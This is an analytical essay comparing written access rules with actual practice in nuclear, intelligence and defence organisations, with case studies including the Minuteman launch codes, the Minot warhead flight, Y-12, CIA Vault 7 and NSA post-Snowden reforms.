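# Written access rules and actual practice in high-security organisations, and what this implies for AI systems

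## What is an access rule, and what counts as not following it?

An access rule is a written statement of who may enter, see, copy or operate something, and under what conditions. Nuclear plants write access rules for their vaults, and intelligence agencies write them for their files. AI companies write them for model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and, in usage policies, for what customers may do with the finished product. Practice is what people with access ordinarily do. It can differ greatly from the rule without outsiders noticing, since they mostly see the text.

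A high-security organisation is one that screens its staff and limits their movements because it holds something whose theft, disclosure or misuse could do grave harm to people elsewhere. Nuclear weapons plants, civilian sites with weapons-usable material, intelligence agencies and parts of the armed forces clearly qualify. AI developers are a newer case, and it is less clear whether they qualify.

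### The vocabulary of access

The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, a US government dictionary for secure computing, defines access control as the process of granting or denying specific requests. Access control has two steps that people often confuse. Authentication confirms that a person or program is who or what it claims to be, using a badge, a password or a fingerprint. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do.

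Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Need to know applies this principle to information, so even someone with a high clearance may read a document only if their work requires it. Compartments divide secret material into separately controlled portions, so access to one does not give access to another. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive act, so that neither can do it alone. An audit log records who used which access and when. An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether or not they mean harm.

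A technical control is a lock, permission setting or program that makes a forbidden act impossible or harder, whatever the person intends. An access rule may be backed by a technical control, or it may depend entirely on staff being willing to follow it.

### One rule, from the text to the night shift

One example of an access rule is "two authorised people must be present when this vault is open". US law has a similar rule for civilian sites that hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium. eCFR's *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* states: "Access to material access areas shall include at least two individuals." The NRC, which regulates US civilian nuclear sites, defines a material access area as a place that contains nuclear material inside a vault or building whose roof, walls and floor are each a physical barrier.

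Those eleven words leave open whether the second person must be awake, understand the work, or have the other person in view. Another part of the regulation partly addresses this by requiring continuing observation of people inside the area. For certain unoccupied vaults, the site must also arrange for someone other than the alarm-station operator to be present at, or know about, any entry. Knowing about an entry is a weaker requirement than being present, since a phone call is enough to meet it.

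The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order for work on nuclear weapons, is far more exacting. Each member of a two-person team must:

- hold certification in the Human Reliability Program, which screens people for reliability and for physical and mental suitability;
- have authorised access to the area;
- have technical knowledge of the task;
- know the relevant safety and security requirements;
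- be in a position to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act and take appropriate action.

When the weapon is in one of its more vulnerable states, such as with its conventional explosive exposed, no one may come within about six feet of it alone. The team then works through the procedure in a fixed order: someone reads each step aloud, the team performs it, and someone records that it is complete.

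The last of the five conditions gives the rule most of its value, because two people in a room protect the material only if each would notice the other doing something wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, includes the same idea in its glossary entry for *dual authorization*, which requires each person to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures.

Someone then has to choose equipment to enforce the written rule. A site can fit the vault with two locks and give the keys to different people, so that one person would have trouble opening it alone. The weapons order accepts a dual-lock system in place of a team when nobody is working on the weapon. A site that wants to spend less might fit one lock and put a notice on the door. Even two locks control only the opening of the vault, and once it is open, either keyholder can leave the other alone there.

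The next requirement is a roster with two qualified people on every shift and cover for breaks and illness. A companion order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), requires contractors to enrol only the minimum number of people necessary for effective operations in the Human Reliability Program. This is a sensible application of least privilege to staffing, but it makes night shifts harder to fill because fewer people are available.

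The log comes last. A US civilian site must record each escorted visitor's name, employer, citizenship and host, along with the date, time and purpose of the visit. It must keep the record for three years after the last entry. The vault in the example could have a simpler log, with two names, a time in and a time out.

Suppose somebody has to return a container to the vault at two in the morning. The roster shows two qualified people, but one of them is dealing with an alarm at the far end of the site. Her colleague can wait forty minutes for her, or he can take her key from the guardroom, put the container away in three minutes, and ask her to sign the log when she gets back. If he takes her key, the log will still have both names in the morning and the container will be where it should be, so the record will look the same as if they had both been at the door.

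### Four kinds of gap

The borrowed key is only one way practice can differ from a rule. Four situations look similar at first but need different remedies.

Sometimes an action breaks no rule because nobody wrote one. The Energy Department's safeguards order leaves locks and keys, vault construction and entry screening to plans that each site draws up and a federal official approves. If neither that plan nor any other directive requires two people at a given vault, an employee who goes in alone has broken no rule, however unwise that may be. The weapons order likewise exempts emergencies that need the department's Accident Response Group, and other directives cover those. It makes no sense to blame staff for non-compliance where no rule applies, and someone has to write one.

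In other cases the rule is written down but no technical control enforces it. The psychologist James Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, gives an example from outside security, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in March 1987. The ship sailed with its bow doors open, against shipping regulations. Two officers had to supervise three widely spaced operations. The master had no direct means of checking the doors and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Management had earlier refused to install warning lights on the bridge because of the expense. Fitting them to the rest of the fleet later cost a few hundred pounds a ship.

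A third possibility is that the control exists and people work around it. A workaround is an informal way of getting the job done that avoids a rule or a technical control. The key in the guardroom is an example. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe a photograph of a security door propped wide open, from a US government audit of Russian nuclear sites published in 2001. The staff had left the door open on the day the American auditors visited. Bunn and Sagan infer that the staff did not see an open door as a problem. This seems right, because people who thought they were doing wrong would have shut it for the visit.

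Finally, people may follow a rule exactly after it has stopped serving its purpose. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced both men to help, and stole £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, and he was acquitted.) The managers followed the two-person rule, but it was designed to stop one dishonest manager and gave no protection when both were coerced. Reason describes another case, from the oil platform Piper Alpha, which caught fire in July 1988. The emergency procedure told the crew to gather in the galley area, which turned out to lie in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down to the bottom of the platform.

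Which description fits depends on the rule's exact wording as well as the conduct. If the second person at the vault falls asleep, a rule that requires only "at least two individuals" is still kept to the letter, though its purpose is lost. The same nap clearly breaches the Energy Department's five conditions, because a sleeping person cannot detect anything. The same behaviour therefore produces more recorded breaches under a detailed rule than under a vague one, which can distort comparisons of compliance figures between organisations.

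### Errors and violations

Reason became interested in rule-breaking after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, in which the operators made mistakes but also deliberately departed from safe operating procedures just before the explosions. He distinguished errors from violations. In an error, the action or the plan behind it goes wrong unintentionally. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm. A guard who locks up wrongly believing that a colleague has signed the log has made an error. The man who borrowed the key committed a violation. Reason treats sabotage separately because the saboteur also intends the damage.

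He distinguishes several kinds of violation, and each has a counterpart at the vault.

Routine violations are habitual corner-cutting. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people wear across a park's grass when the planned paths take a longer route. They are common where the organisation rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. Examples include holding a badge-controlled door for the person behind and signing the vault log at the end of a shift for entries the signer did not witness. Normalisation of deviance is the process by which a whole group comes to regard such a habit as acceptable because nothing bad has followed.

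Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, arise when the job cannot be done within the rules. His example comes from British Rail, whose rule book barred shunters (the workers who couple wagons together) from standing between wagons while a locomotive was pushing them together. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so a shunter could join those wagons directly only by breaking the rule. In Reason's account, organisations tend to add a prohibition after each accident, which narrows the range of permitted actions without changing what the job requires. The same problem arises when a vault requires two qualified people, only one is on the night roster, and a container must go back before morning. People who find that the forbidden method is also easier may adopt it permanently.

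Optimising violations serve a private goal that has little to do with the task, such as excitement or showing off. Reason's example is a mariner who steers close to an approaching ship to relieve the boredom of a voyage. The best-known case involving access may be the physicist Richard Feynman, who cracked safes as pranks during the wartime atomic bomb project and, according to Bunn and Sagan, was barred from certain facilities. The label doesn't fit him perfectly, because he also wanted to expose the safes' weaknesses.

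Exceptional violations happen in rare or novel circumstances. Reason describes two people inspecting an oil pipeline. One jumps into a pit and collapses from poisonous gas. His partner has been trained for exactly this situation and knows he should radio for help, but he jumps in after him. A guard at the vault would commit the same kind of violation by running in alone because someone inside has stopped answering. Some organisations provide an emergency override for such moments. It permits entry past the limit and leaves a record for later review, so using it is not a violation.

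These categories don't determine whether the person did the right thing. The divers on Piper Alpha broke a rule and were right to, which Reason calls a correct violation. The only mistake their obedient colleagues made was to trust a bad rule.

Official usage differs from Reason's. In the Energy Department's safeguards order, a violation is an event in which loss or compromise has occurred or is suspected, while an infraction is a procedural lapse that has so far caused neither. The department would record a month of solo entries with nothing missing as infractions, but Reason would call them violations. Someone who looked up only the official violations for that month could find none.

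### Decoupling

Reason's categories apply to individuals. For organisations, sociologists use the term decoupling, an idea John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in 1977. It means that an organisation's daily work is separate from its formal rules, though it still presents those rules as its own. *Inevitable violations* (Catino, 2026) summarises the idea as follows. Organisations adopt formal structures because the outside world expects them. Where those expectations interfere with efficient work, an informal structure develops alongside the official one. The organisation stays respectable by keeping the formal structure while using the informal one to get work done, and it can continue this way as long as inspection remains minimal and ceremonial.

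One guard letting in one friend is a violation, but not decoupling. An example of decoupling is when supervisors know that people enter alone at night, yet the security plan they send to the regulator still includes the two-person rule.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, people either do not carry out the rule or consistently break it, as when the second person is missing from the vault. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out the rule, but its connection to the intended result is unclear. An example is a vault where the second person turns up and signs every night, but nobody has shown that this makes theft less likely. Bromley and Powell think means-ends decoupling is now more common, especially where results are hard to measure or legal requirements concern procedure more than outcomes. Security seems to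 meet both conditions, since thefts that did not happen cannot be counted.

The British Rail shunters repeatedly broke the rule, which is policy-practice decoupling by Bromley and Powell's definitions. Catino classifies the case as means-ends decoupling because the rule did not fit the task. That is a fair account of why the shunters broke it, but it seems clearer to keep the means-ends label for rules that people actually follow.

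### Why so much of the evidence comes from hospitals

Evidence about practice inside high-security organisations is thin, and secrecy is only part of the reason. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear plant operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, but that nothing comparable existed for security incidents when they wrote. Public evidence therefore comes mostly from scandals, audits and court cases, which are a poor sample for judging everyday practice. After listing many failures, Bunn and Sagan add that staff at nuclear power facilities do not routinely violate security procedures, though they do not follow them universally or strictly either.

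Hospitals have many of the same controls as high-security organisations, including personal log-ins, restricted records, locked drug cabinets, second signatures and audit logs, though they are not high-security organisations in the sense used here. They also let researchers observe staff and publish what they find, which a weapons plant is unlikely to allow. An observer with permission can spend a night shift on a ward, count how often nurses share a password, and ask them why.

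How often ward staff work around access rules is no guide to how often staff at a nuclear site do. A nurse who cannot open a record may have a patient deteriorating in front of her, whereas a delay at a vault usually just wastes time and annoys people. The reasons people give for workarounds probably generalise better than the rates.

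## How far did practice depart from the rules in nuclear weapons organisations?

The Minuteman is a nuclear missile that the US Air Force has kept in underground silos since 1962. Two officers in a buried bunker, the launch control centre, watch over a group of missiles. In the 1970s, they had to enable the missiles before turning their keys to fire them, because a missile that had not been enabled would not respond to a launch command.

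Enabling required an eight-digit code, which a crew member set by hand on eight small numbered thumbwheels on the control centre's launch enable panel. When someone moved a switch on that panel, the code went to a second panel, which transmitted the enable command. As long as only higher command knew the code, a crew that turned its keys without orders could not launch, but the code gave no protection against a crew that already knew it.

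Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command systems, claimed that the crews did know the code and that it was 00000000. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he wrote that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, set the digits to zero because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with an authorised one. The launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in anything else. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Blair in January 2004 that he had personally seen to the installation of the locks. He said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when he heard about the zeros.

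The Air Force denied the claim, telling the House Armed Services Committee that an eight-zero code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair later quoted the sentence with the words "enable or launch". Both versions are about whether the code was used, and nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war, so on a narrow reading the denial could be true even if every panel was set to zeros.

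### The manual and the official history

Blair (2015) answered the denial with quotations from Air Force documents. According to one of them, an unclassified Minuteman technical manual in the version effective from June 1973, the thumbwheels "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. This establishes the wheels' normal setting but not which code enabled the missiles, since a bicycle lock can also be left at zeros when its combination is something else.

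The launch checklist in the same manual is strong evidence against that second reading. At step 5 a crew member moves the enable switch, and no earlier step involves entering a code. A crew that followed the list would have sent the enable command with the wheels still set to zeros. This inference rests on a missing step, but it is strong and agrees with Blair's memory of doing the job. Blair also recalls that the checklist had crews double-check the zeros, but this has weaker support because he quotes no such line from it.

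By March 1978 the procedure had changed. The wheels now rested at a row of P7s, and a new step, 16A, required a crew member to insert an unlock code before moving the switch. Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in the series of manuals going back to 1962.

The best evidence is probably a passage in SAC's declassified history of 1977, because it doesn't depend on Blair's memory or on a close reading of a checklist. SAC's historians wrote that the command needed to end the control centre's independent launch capability by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC" (the launch control centre). Since the code had to be there to be removed, crews almost certainly had everything they needed inside the bunker to enable their missiles before the change.

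The dispute is about whether the enabling code was eight zeros. The manual and the checklist make this very likely, but none of the passages Blair quotes explicitly identifies 00000000 as the code. The choice of digits did not affect the danger of a rogue crew, since a crew could have used a random number just as easily if it was on a card in the bunker.

It is harder to say which rule SAC broke. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched the history of nuclear locks, thinks Blair's column mixed up two devices. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) explained that a permissive action link sits inside the weapon and blocks its detonation, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled the launch vehicle. The government wanted permissive action links mainly for weapons that were held by allies or that an enemy might capture near the front, not as a guard against American launch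 officers. Bellovin was therefore not particularly surprised by the zeros, though he thought Blair had been right about the risk of someone seizing a silo.

If Bellovin is right, SAC may have broken no written order on permissive action links. It still defeated a control that the defense secretary thought he had put in place. The crews did what their checklist required, so an inspector checking them against it would have found full compliance.

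There were also safeguards besides the code. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes a system in which a launch command from a single crew counts as one vote. The command takes effect only after a timer has run for at least thirty minutes, and any of the four other crews in the squadron can veto it in that time. Two officers with the code could therefore start a launch, but it would go ahead only if no other surviving crew vetoed it.

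### Sleeping on duty

Minuteman crews also worked under a two-person rule whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. Blair says that crews slept on duty all along and that the Air Force knew and ignored it. His account is some evidence because he was there, but he gives no figures and cites no document for this part.

The next change is better documented. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. Each remaining crew would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one officer nap during the shift. That left only one officer awake with the launch controls and the enable code. To address this, a programme called Rivet Save removed the code from the control centre and installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code from outside. The unlock code would arrive with the launch order.

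SAC's historians say the change was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch while one crew member slept. SAC therefore relaxed its rule to permit what crews were, on Blair's account, already doing, and changed the hardware to compensate. In 2004 Blair had hinted at a more flattering explanation, recalling that he co-wrote an article in 1977 urging the Air Force to activate the locks and that it did so the same year. Bellovin read this as an official response to the article. The history that Blair quoted eleven years later points to staffing costs, although both explanations could be partly true.

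The relaxed rule, in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), allows one crew member at a time to sleep, but "both must be awake and capable of detecting an unauthorized act" in seven situations. These include a possible leak of codes, a broken seal on sensitive equipment, most visits by outsiders, and an open blast door (the heavy door that closes off the control centre).

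In 2013, two missile launch crews deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept, the first at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in April and the second at Malmstrom in Montana in May. The rule requiring both officers to be awake when the door was open was still in force, and was meant to prevent unauthorised access to the launch centre. The Associated Press reported both cases that October, and Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised its report. The Air Force gave the commander and deputy of each crew an administrative punishment. Lt. Gen. James Kowalski, who headed the command responsible for the missiles, called it a problem of discipline, not training. According to the report, neither crew's missiles were compromised.

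The rules allowed an officer to nap and, by implication, allowed the door to be open, but not both at once. An officer who had slept legitimately on dozens of shifts would have needed to remember that the rules changed when someone came to the door. This may be why Kowalski felt he had to rule out training as the cause. Two detected cases in one year don't show how often officers slept with the door open.

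Launch officers broke other rules too. In 2014 investigators discovered that 34 of them had cheated on their monthly certification exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. The exams affect access control indirectly, because the two-person rule relies on both people being qualified.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its wings, and nobody on board knew they were there. The plan was to move twelve cruise missiles whose warheads had already been removed. The missiles hung from two pylons, the frames that attach missiles to the aircraft, with six on each.

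According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the trouble began when Minot staff changed the schedule, replacing one of the two pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry date. They corrected the movement plan but not the internal documents that people used for daily work. Nobody had prepared one of the pylons on the old list for the flight, so it still had its warheads.

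Missiles with live and dummy payloads look the same from outside, so the procedure had four groups check them in turn:

- The breakout crew, which opens the storage building, had to verify the payload of every missile there before anything else happened. It did not do this properly.
- The convoy crew had to verify the payloads before towing the pylons away. It did not.
- The crew chief at the aircraft had to verify them before accepting the load. He did not.
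- The aircrew had to check every missile on both pylons before accepting the aircraft's load. It did not.

Senator Carl Levin listed further failures at a February 2008 hearing, and the Air Force's witness agreed that his list was fairly accurate. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), a deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon's number did not match the one on the plan, but he neither told his supervisor nor asked for a check of the payload. The munitions scheduling office approved the move without verifying the pylon's status. The aircraft commander did not confirm that anyone had checked each missile, and left out a required entry in his preflight log.

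Everyone believed the missiles were harmless, so the aircraft stood at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. Nobody realised where the warheads were for more than 36 hours, until a convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them. The weapons were never armed. An Air Force general assured the senators that they had always been in the hands of America's airmen, but conceded when Levin questioned him that the pilots had not known what they were carrying.

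Maj. Gen. Douglas Raaberg, who led the first investigation, estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty. About ten had broken five specific procedures, and another ten to fifteen had contributed to three scheduling errors. The Air Force took action against 13 people under military law, removed seven leaders from their posts, and temporarily decertified 90 people while it worked out who was responsible.

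Crews skipped the checks partly out of habit. The first verification should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work going on. Crews at Minot routinely did several tasks at once to save time, and that day they were hitching the trailer to the tow vehicle while the verification was still under way. Staff had once marked pylons of dummy missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007 they used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. The Defense Science Board could find no written directive that described the marking, so using only a sheet of paper may not have broken any rule.

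The written rules had also weakened. Crews handling bomber weapons once had to check serial numbers and sign a formal document at each handover, but the Air Force had dropped that requirement for bombers while keeping it for missile warheads that travel off base. Checklists still required the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", but some people did not take this to mean physically looking.

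Investigators disagreed about how far the problem went. The Air Force's witnesses blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. The Defense Science Board thought the problems had developed over more than a decade. In a written statement, Senator John Warner pointed out that the first investigation had called the incident isolated but had also described a long decline in discipline. He said these conclusions seemed at odds.

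The board's position is more convincing, mainly because it interviewed other breakout, convoy, load and aircrews and found significant confusion about what the procedures required. Confusion among crews who had nothing to do with the flight is hard to explain if the fault lay with a few careless airmen. The interviews do not show how often those crews had skipped a check, and crews who were confused about a rule may still have followed it most of the time.

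The flight probably did not break a safety rule simply by carrying nuclear weapons over the United States. The journalist Eric Schlosser wrote that it did, but Blair corrected him, explaining that the regulations of the time treated air transport as the preferred method. The crews were at fault for moving live warheads without authorisation and without checking for them.

The US military had also mistakenly shipped intercontinental missile components to Taiwan in 2006. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which the defense secretary appointed in June 2008, cited both incidents as signs that the Air Force was mishandling nuclear weapons and related equipment.

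### Alarms, monitors and safes

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enough highly enriched uranium in one building for thousands of nuclear weapons. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached that building on foot. Bunn and Sagan use official inquiries to reconstruct how the protesters got there.

The protesters went through four layers of fences before dawn and set off several intrusion detectors. Guards normally check an alarm by camera or in person. But the site had a new detection system that produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Cameras that would have shown them the cause of an alarm had been broken for months. Management had tolerated both problems. Nobody responded until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of the building and pouring blood on it. Heavily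 armed guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work that nobody had told them about.

The guards had some excuse for assuming that alarms were false, because nearly all of them were. The managers who left the cameras broken had less excuse, because working cameras would have let guards quickly dismiss each false alarm. The guard force at Y-12 had looked much better in mock attacks some years earlier, but it had been warned about them in advance.

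Bunn and Sagan report that some nuclear guards in both the United States and Russia slept on duty, patrolled without ammunition, or switched off intrusion detectors because they were tired of false alarms. Shift managers apparently wanted the guns unloaded to prevent accidental shootings during their shifts. In one American case from before the September 2001 attacks, an inspector found a guard asleep for more than half an hour. The incident did not count as a serious problem, on the grounds that no terrorists were attacking at the time.

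Staff at a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s switched off a radiation monitor once a week. Matthew Bunn visited the site and saw two monitors, one American and one Russian, in the hallway leading to a vault of weapons-grade material. Everyone leaving the vault had to pass through both, so that anyone carrying nuclear material out would set them off. His guide explained that the building next door made medical isotopes, and that on Thursdays the chemical separation there sent enough radiation up the chimney to trigger the American monitor. The staff turned it off on those days and relied on the less sensitive Russian one.

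This was a reasonable response to a machine that would otherwise have sounded all day, but it meant that every employee also knew which day to choose for a theft. The evidence is only one visitor's anecdote, though an unusually direct one, because an official described the practice to a foreign security expert and apparently saw no reason to hide it.

Richard Feynman's wartime safecracking at Los Alamos shows that such problems are as old as nuclear weapons. Barring him from certain facilities did not make the safes harder to open. The story comes from Feynman's memoir, and he enjoyed telling it, so the details should be treated with some caution. Bunn and Sagan say that the Energy Department's laboratories have been known ever since for widespread violations of security rules, but they warn that the 1999 official report they cite for this may be unfairly negative.

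### How typical are these cases?

Bunn and Sagan add the caveat that staff at nuclear power facilities do not routinely violate security procedures, but they give no figures. Most of the cases here come from weapons organisations, so the caveat is only a rough guide to them. It does show that Bunn and Sagan, who had studied many failures, did not think failure was normal.

To find out how often crews broke the rules, someone would have to watch a sample of ordinary missile moves, including ones where nothing went wrong. The number of scandals is not enough, because it also depends on how often violations are caught. If crews moved missiles a thousand times a year, five scandals could mean that they skipped the checks five times and were caught each time, or that they skipped them five hundred times and were caught on five of them.

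A list of scandals can mislead in either direction. It leaves out every night when both officers stayed awake as required, which makes staff look worse than they are. It also leaves out violations that did no harm, which makes them look better. If the second pylon at Minot had carried dummy payloads as planned, the same people could have skipped the same checks, and the records would have shown a routine delivery.

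These cases also came to light for reasons that had little to do with how common such events were. Blair had served in the bunkers and was willing to talk about it, the protesters at Y-12 wanted attention, and a convoy crew at Barksdale happened to look at its missiles.

Official incident counts would be a better source if they were broken down by type. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 "Dull Sword" incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They range from mechanical faults in handling equipment to security lapses and deliberate violations of safety rules. Blair does not say how many incidents were of each type or how many operations the Air Force carried out in those years. Without both numbers, the total is weak evidence of how often crews broke the rules.

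## How far did practice depart from the rules in intelligence and defence agencies?

Much of what the public knows about everyday security in intelligence agencies comes from official inquiries into leaks. These inquiries have the same bias as the evidence from the missile scandals, but the investigators could usually compare what people did with what the rules required. Those rules protect the agencies' own secrets, unlike the rules on FBI searches of surveillance data, which protect the public.

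### The CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA appointed a task force, and that October the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. A redacted excerpt is public because it became evidence in a court case in 2020. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained it from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

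The tools came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, a CIA unit that built them on its own software development network, DevLAN. The network held source code and a platform where staff shared documents. The task force concluded that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from the unit in spring 2016. The range is so wide because DevLAN had no system for monitoring what its users did. The government charged Joshua Schulte, a former employee. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reported that his first trial ended in a mistrial in March 2020. A second jury convicted him in 2022.

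The task force wrote that day-to-day security in the unit "had become woefully lax". It also accepted the unit's defence that DevLAN "complied with all Agency requirements at the time of the breach". Both statements can be true, because most of the weaknesses it found were things that no rule prohibited:

- Nobody monitored users' activity, and the servers had no robust way of auditing it. The CIA had these safeguards on its main office network but did not then require them on "mission systems" like DevLAN, which individual units ran for their own work. The unit broke no rule here, and no control existed.
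- Users shared administrator passwords. A control existed in this case, and sharing defeated it, since a log can't show which of several people typed the same password. The unredacted text identifies no rule against sharing. There may still have been one, because the system could meet its requirements while its users broke theirs.
- DevLAN had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives. Any control that did exist was too weak to matter, and the task force cited no rule that the unit had broken.
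- The unit had not put most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments. This went against the need-to-know principle, but the CIA had apparently not made compartments a requirement for the network. The task force recommended stricter guidelines for such tools.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Again, no control existed and the task force cited no broken rule.

The unit's certificate was therefore accurate and nearly worthless, which Bromley and Powell would probably call means-ends decoupling.

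One DevLAN folder, called Gold, was better protected. It held the finished versions of the tools, and the task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. WikiLeaks had been publishing older material even though the newer versions in Gold were easier to use, which would be odd if it had both. The technical control the unit had installed there may have worked, but Gold was also several terabytes in size, which made it harder to copy and may partly explain why WikiLeaks apparently did not get it.

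The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year after it happened. The task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the files to a foreign state that kept quiet. *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes a Washington Post report that the breach caused the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations.

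The task force thought it unfair to blame the unit's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft. It put more weight on the long-standing practice of letting units run their own systems outside the main IT department, on the grounds that they needed speed and special functions. The owners of these systems could decide "how or if they will police themselves". No single officer had the power to make sure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for insecure systems.

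In his letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Wyden also argued that it had been a mistake to exempt the intelligence agencies from the baseline cybersecurity requirements that the law sets for the rest of the federal government. An outside requirement might well have helped, but the exemption can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA had secured its main office network without being forced to.

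### The NSA after Snowden

The CIA task force conceded that the agency had been too slow to install safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches elsewhere in the government. The best known of those breaches was at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems.

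The NSA responded in June 2013 with a programme called Secure the Net, which came to include 40 measures. Its director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress wanted the measures checked, so the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, audited seven of them in the first half of 2016 and visited four sites. It chose measures it thought mattered most for security, all of them concerned with privileged access, the extra access that system administrators need to maintain and configure computers. This access can let them reach far more than an ordinary user can. The government declassified the audit the following year, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017).

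| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Carried out | The NSA had defined tiers of access according to people's tasks |
| Count the administrators and remove privileges that they did not need | Carried out | The NSA had sorted administrators into three tiers and withdrawn some privileges |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly carried out | The NSA had no guidance on managing keys, and server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
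| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partly carried out | The requirement did not cover all high-risk administrators |
| Use technology to oversee privileged users | Not carried out effectively | The NSA had not extended monitoring to all privileged users |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not carried out | The number rose after the NSA began enrolling users again |
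| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not carried out | The number rose for a year after the NSA set a baseline |

The two-person measure had the same weakness as the vault with two locks, because someone who had entered a machine room properly could find the equipment inside unlocked.

The two failed reductions are the clearest departures from what the NSA had promised, though it had recorded both as complete. They failed partly because the NSA had never known how many people had this access. It had tracked privileged users on a manual spreadsheet that it no longer had. Its list of data transfer agents, the people who may use removable media to move data, had become corrupted in the months before the Snowden leak.

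In January 2014 the NSA made everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent apply from scratch. It received fewer applications than its earlier estimate of how many agents it had, and recorded the difference as a reduction, although it admitted it could not support the estimate. The real numbers remain secret, but suppose the NSA had estimated that it had 1,000 agents and then received 800 applications. It would have reported a cut of 200 even if there had never been more than 800 agents.

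The NSA withdrew access from some privileged users and required them to justify getting it back, which they did between July and September 2013. It recorded the reduction as complete in July, when these requests had only just begun. The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users it had before and after the reduction, but the agency could not produce supporting documents.

In 2015 the NSA told Congress that measures in the programme were complete when they were not. The inspector general found that in some cases staff wrote the internal report on a measure only after they had declared it finished. The agency's chief information officer defended the programme as "a good news story", arguing that the agency had acted quickly in an emergency and that no set of measures could remove every insider risk. His deputy said that the work on data transfer agents, who can carry data out of the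 building, was meant to identify and vet them, not to reduce their number. These points are reasonable, but the urgency of summer 2013 does not explain why the agency gave Congress incorrect information two years later.

The NSA identified sensible fixes within months of the leak, and some of them worked. It was much worse at finding out whether the others had worked. The audit doesn't give a failure rate for the whole programme, because the auditors chose the riskiest measures to examine and the other 33 may have gone better.

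Other agencies seem to have learned less. The auditors were examining the NSA's controls on removable media in the same spring that the CIA employee was copying files from a network with no effective controls.

### What Jack Teixeira's supervisors saw

The NSA and CIA reforms concentrated heavily on automated monitoring. In the case of Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, people noticed the warning signs themselves. He served in the 102nd Intelligence Wing on Cape Cod and shared top-secret documents, including intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine, with a group on the chat platform Discord. Authorities arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

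The Secretary of the Air Force ordered an inspector general's investigation of the wing, separate from the criminal case. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, the investigation examined whether people had complied with policies, procedures and standards. It also looked at the environment in the unit and at organisations outside it.

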